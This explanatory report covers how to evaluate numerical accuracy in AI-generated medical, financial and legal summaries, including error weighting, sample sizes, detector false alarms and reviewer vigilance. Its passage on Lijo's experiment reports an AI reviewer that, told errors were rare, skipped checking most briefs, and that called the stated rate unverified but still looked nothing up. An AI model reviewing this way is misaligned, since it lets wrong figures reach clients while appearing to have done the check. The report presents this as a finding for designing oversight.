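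People don't always agree on what counts as an omission. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reviewers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes for the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't critical, but doctors can also forget things that matter. The people who will use the summaries should decide what counts as an omission when they agree on the list.

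### Weighting errors by harm

An evaluation should give a wrong dose more weight than a wrong page count. But *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation that found only one that analysed risks to patients.

Asgari and colleagues rated each type of major error by the severity of its possible consequence and by its likelihood, then combined the two ratings. Severity ranged from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. Likelihood ranged from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of cases, to "very high", for errors in more than 90%. The lowest likelihood category is too broad for a widely used product. An error in 0.5% of notes would affect 500 patients in every 100,000 but get the same likelihood rating as an error that affected only one.

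The size of a numerical error is a poor measure of harm. In one case, the scribe with video recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, an error of only 10%, but the wrong dose may correspond to a different product. A reader may immediately spot that a large bank can't have revenue of $3.4 million, but miss last year's profit reported as this year's because it looks plausible. Severity should reflect both the consequence of using the wrong number and the chance that the reader will notice the error before using it.

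Evaluators can use the same approach for financial and legal documents, although the consequences of errors differ. A wrong profit figure could lead to a bad investment, and a missed deadline could end a claim. An organisation could rate each item on its list as critical, important or minor before the test, so that nobody can downgrade an error after seeing which model made it.

A weighted total can hide the most serious errors. If a critical error counts ten points and a minor one counts one, a summariser with a single wrong dose gets the same total as one with ten misrounded percentages. The report should give the number of errors at each level of harm before any weighted total.

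### Having two people judge a sample

At least two people should independently judge a sample of the summaries, with another person to settle disagreements. Because most numbers are right, the judges would agree on nearly all of them even by chance, so it is more useful to report how many errors each person found and how many both found than how often they agreed.

These counts also give a rough estimate of how many errors both people missed. If one person finds 40 wrong numbers, the other finds 35 and they have 28 in common, the estimated total is

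40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the two people have found 47 errors, so about three are probably still undetected. This estimate assumes that they miss errors independently. But both are likely to miss the hardest errors, such as a figure from the wrong period, so the true total is probably higher.

### How many numbers to check

A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a summariser gets each number wrong with probability p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

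upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To support a claim of fewer than one wrong number in 1,000 with 95% confidence, an evaluator must check about 3,000 numbers and find no errors, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. One error raises the requirement to about 4,750 numbers, and two raise it to about 6,300.

Even a good summariser will often fail such a test. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting all 3,000 numbers right. An organisation should therefore plan for a larger sample and decide in advance how many errors it will accept, rather than repeat the small test until the summariser passes.

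Small samples leave the true error rate uncertain. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked 618 numbers in five AI-written scientific papers and found one wrong. That is an error rate of 0.16%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.8%, even if all the checks were independent. Asgari and colleagues report that changes to one procedure reduced major omissions from 61 to zero. The zero is from only 25 notes, so up to 11% of such notes could still contain a major omission.

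The result may also be too favourable because the researchers refined their prompts on transcripts that they used again for testing. A final test needs documents that nobody used to adjust the summariser. Menz and colleagues used 10 recordings for development and a separate 100 for the test.

#### Allowing for clusters

Numbers in the same summary aren't independent, because one misread table heading can make several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

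design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is how many numbers the evaluator checks per summary and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same summary. With 11 numbers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The evaluator then needs 9,000 numbers without an error instead of 3,000, which means about 820 summaries.

Checking fewer numbers in each summary reduces the total needed. If the evaluator checks three randomly chosen numbers per summary, the design effect is 1.4 and the total is 4,200 numbers, but they have to come from 1,400 summaries. This saves work only if opening a new document takes little time compared with checking a number. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so the evaluator should estimate it in a pilot test.

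Errors can also cluster by hospital, company or author. In the scribe study, accuracy on strength and form ranged from 86% for one pharmacist's recordings to 100% for others. A test that used only one pharmacist's recordings could have been badly misleading, however many numbers it contained.

In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs with nine figures each and made no errors. If all 1,260 figures were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%. But the briefs covered only 20 sets of filings. If errors depended entirely on the filings, there would be only 20 independent checks, and up to 14% of such sets could cause an error.

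### Why most flags are false alarms

An organisation with thousands of summaries might use an automatic detector to decide which numbers people should check. Suppose the summaries contain 10,000 numbers, of which 1% are wrong, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct numbers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
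| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flags mark real errors, because there are 99 correct numbers for every wrong one. A person using the detector can still find 90 of the 100 errors by checking 585 numbers instead of all 10,000. But reviewers who find that 85% of the flags are false may start dismissing them without looking.

The 5.85% of numbers that the detector flags is also far above the true error rate of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such results using a sample that people have also judged. For error rates, the correction is

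error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected error rate is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. When errors are rare, a small change in the measured false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimated error rate would fall to 0.4%.

To measure a detector's false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 7,300 correct numbers. If they instead counted the errors in a random sample of 7,300 numbers, they would know the error rate to within about a quarter of a point. When errors are rare, counting them by hand is therefore the better way to measure their rate, and a detector is more useful for finding errors to correct.

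The detector's recall and false-alarm rate may also differ between summarisers. For example, a detector that raises more false alarms on rounded figures would overstate the errors of a summariser that rounds often. Such differences could reverse a close comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of one human-checked sample to correct the results of several models.

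### Whether reviewers notice wrong numbers

Many organisations rely on a person to approve each summary, but people can miss most of the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

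The study was small, and the errors weren't specifically numerical. Reviewers sometimes do much better. In the emergency department study, the 50 drafts contained one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A treatment that never happened was probably easier for them to notice than a slightly wrong dose would have been.

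*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revise details such as medication doses. Edits show only the errors that clinicians noticed, however, so a low edit rate could mean either accurate drafts or careless reviewers. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations and that doctors may need access to the source.

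Lijo tested why reviewers miss errors by having Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of people, check financial briefs. The model could look up each figure in the filings. Of the 40 briefs in the main comparison, 30% contained a planted error. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were faulty, it looked up nothing for 29 of the briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

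The reviewing model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. People may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that an organisation should record whether reviewers opened the source, not just whether they approved the summary.

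### What regulators have asked for

Recent rules and guidance put much of the responsibility on the organisations and professionals who use these tools. NHS England tells clinicians that they are professionally responsible for the information an AI scribe collects for them. In June 2025 it warned against using scribes that don't meet NHS standards. According to SSLMCs, which represents GPs, the notice required a clinical safety assessment before use and at least Class 1 medical device status for any product that summarises consultations.

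That minimum may have changed. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter dated 29 July, announced new guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, on the legal status of these products. NHS England has also promised guidance on evaluation and monitoring as part of a programme running through 2026 and 2027.

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that, for privacy, organisations should normally delete recordings and transcripts once someone has verified the summary. After that, nobody can check the summary against its source. The guidance allows organisations to keep the material for a clear reason, such as monitoring the tool's performance, so a hospital should select its test sample before deletion.

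FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, addressed generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. Summarising documents and extracting information from them was the most common use among its member firms, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). FINRA suggests that firms test their tools for accuracy and reliability. FINRA's examples of monitoring include logs of prompts and outputs, records of model versions and human validation, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

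Version records matter because a change that seems sensible can make summaries worse. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. Across 25 notes, this produced 25 major unsupported statements, compared with 4 for a structured prompt that skipped the step. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests testing both before a tool goes into use and as models or uses change. Logs make such tests possible, but someone still has to check the logged summaries against their sources to measure the error rate.

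### Full human checking or automatic screening

A full human check is better only if the reviewers are careful. The table continues the example of 10,000 numbers with 100 errors, assuming that 1,000 of the numbers are critical, such as doses or prison terms, and that 10 of these are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 95% of the errors in the numbers they check, and a hurried one catches a third, as in the study of patient messages.

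| Method | Numbers people check | Errors left | Critical errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried check of everything | 10,000 | 67 | 6.7 |
| Careful check of everything | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Careful check of flagged numbers | 585 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Careful check of all critical numbers and any others flagged | 1,527 | 14 | 0.5 |

The last method leaves no more critical errors than a careful check of everything and takes about 15% of the work. It leaves more non-critical errors, which may be acceptable in an internal briefing but not in a published annual report. Screening also requires the detector to keep its 90% recall on the organisation's own documents, and the tests described earlier show that recall can fall sharply on long documents.

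The harm an error would do can help evaluators decide which numbers to check. In Lijo's experiment, looking up a figure took 3 minutes, and an error that reached the client meant a loss of 600 minutes. Checking a flagged number was clearly worthwhile, because it had about a 15% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of about 92 minutes. An unflagged number had about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, so checking it took more time than it saved. Checking every number becomes worthwhile once an error means a loss of more than about 2,800 minutes, or 47 hours of work. A wrong dose or a missed legal deadline could easily cause a greater loss.

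Linking each number to its source makes careful checking more practical. Menz and colleagues' scribe supplied a transcript and images of the medicine packages, which people could use to resolve all ten of its omissions. For a financial table, the link should show the headings and notes as well as the cell, because the cell with $455 million, seen alone, would seem to confirm the wrong year's operating income.

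Links can't help with a number the summary leaves out, so the reviewer also needs the list of required figures, with each marked as present or missing. An organisation can measure how well its reviewers use these aids by planting a few known errors in the summaries they check. It then removes any planted errors that remain before the summaries go out.
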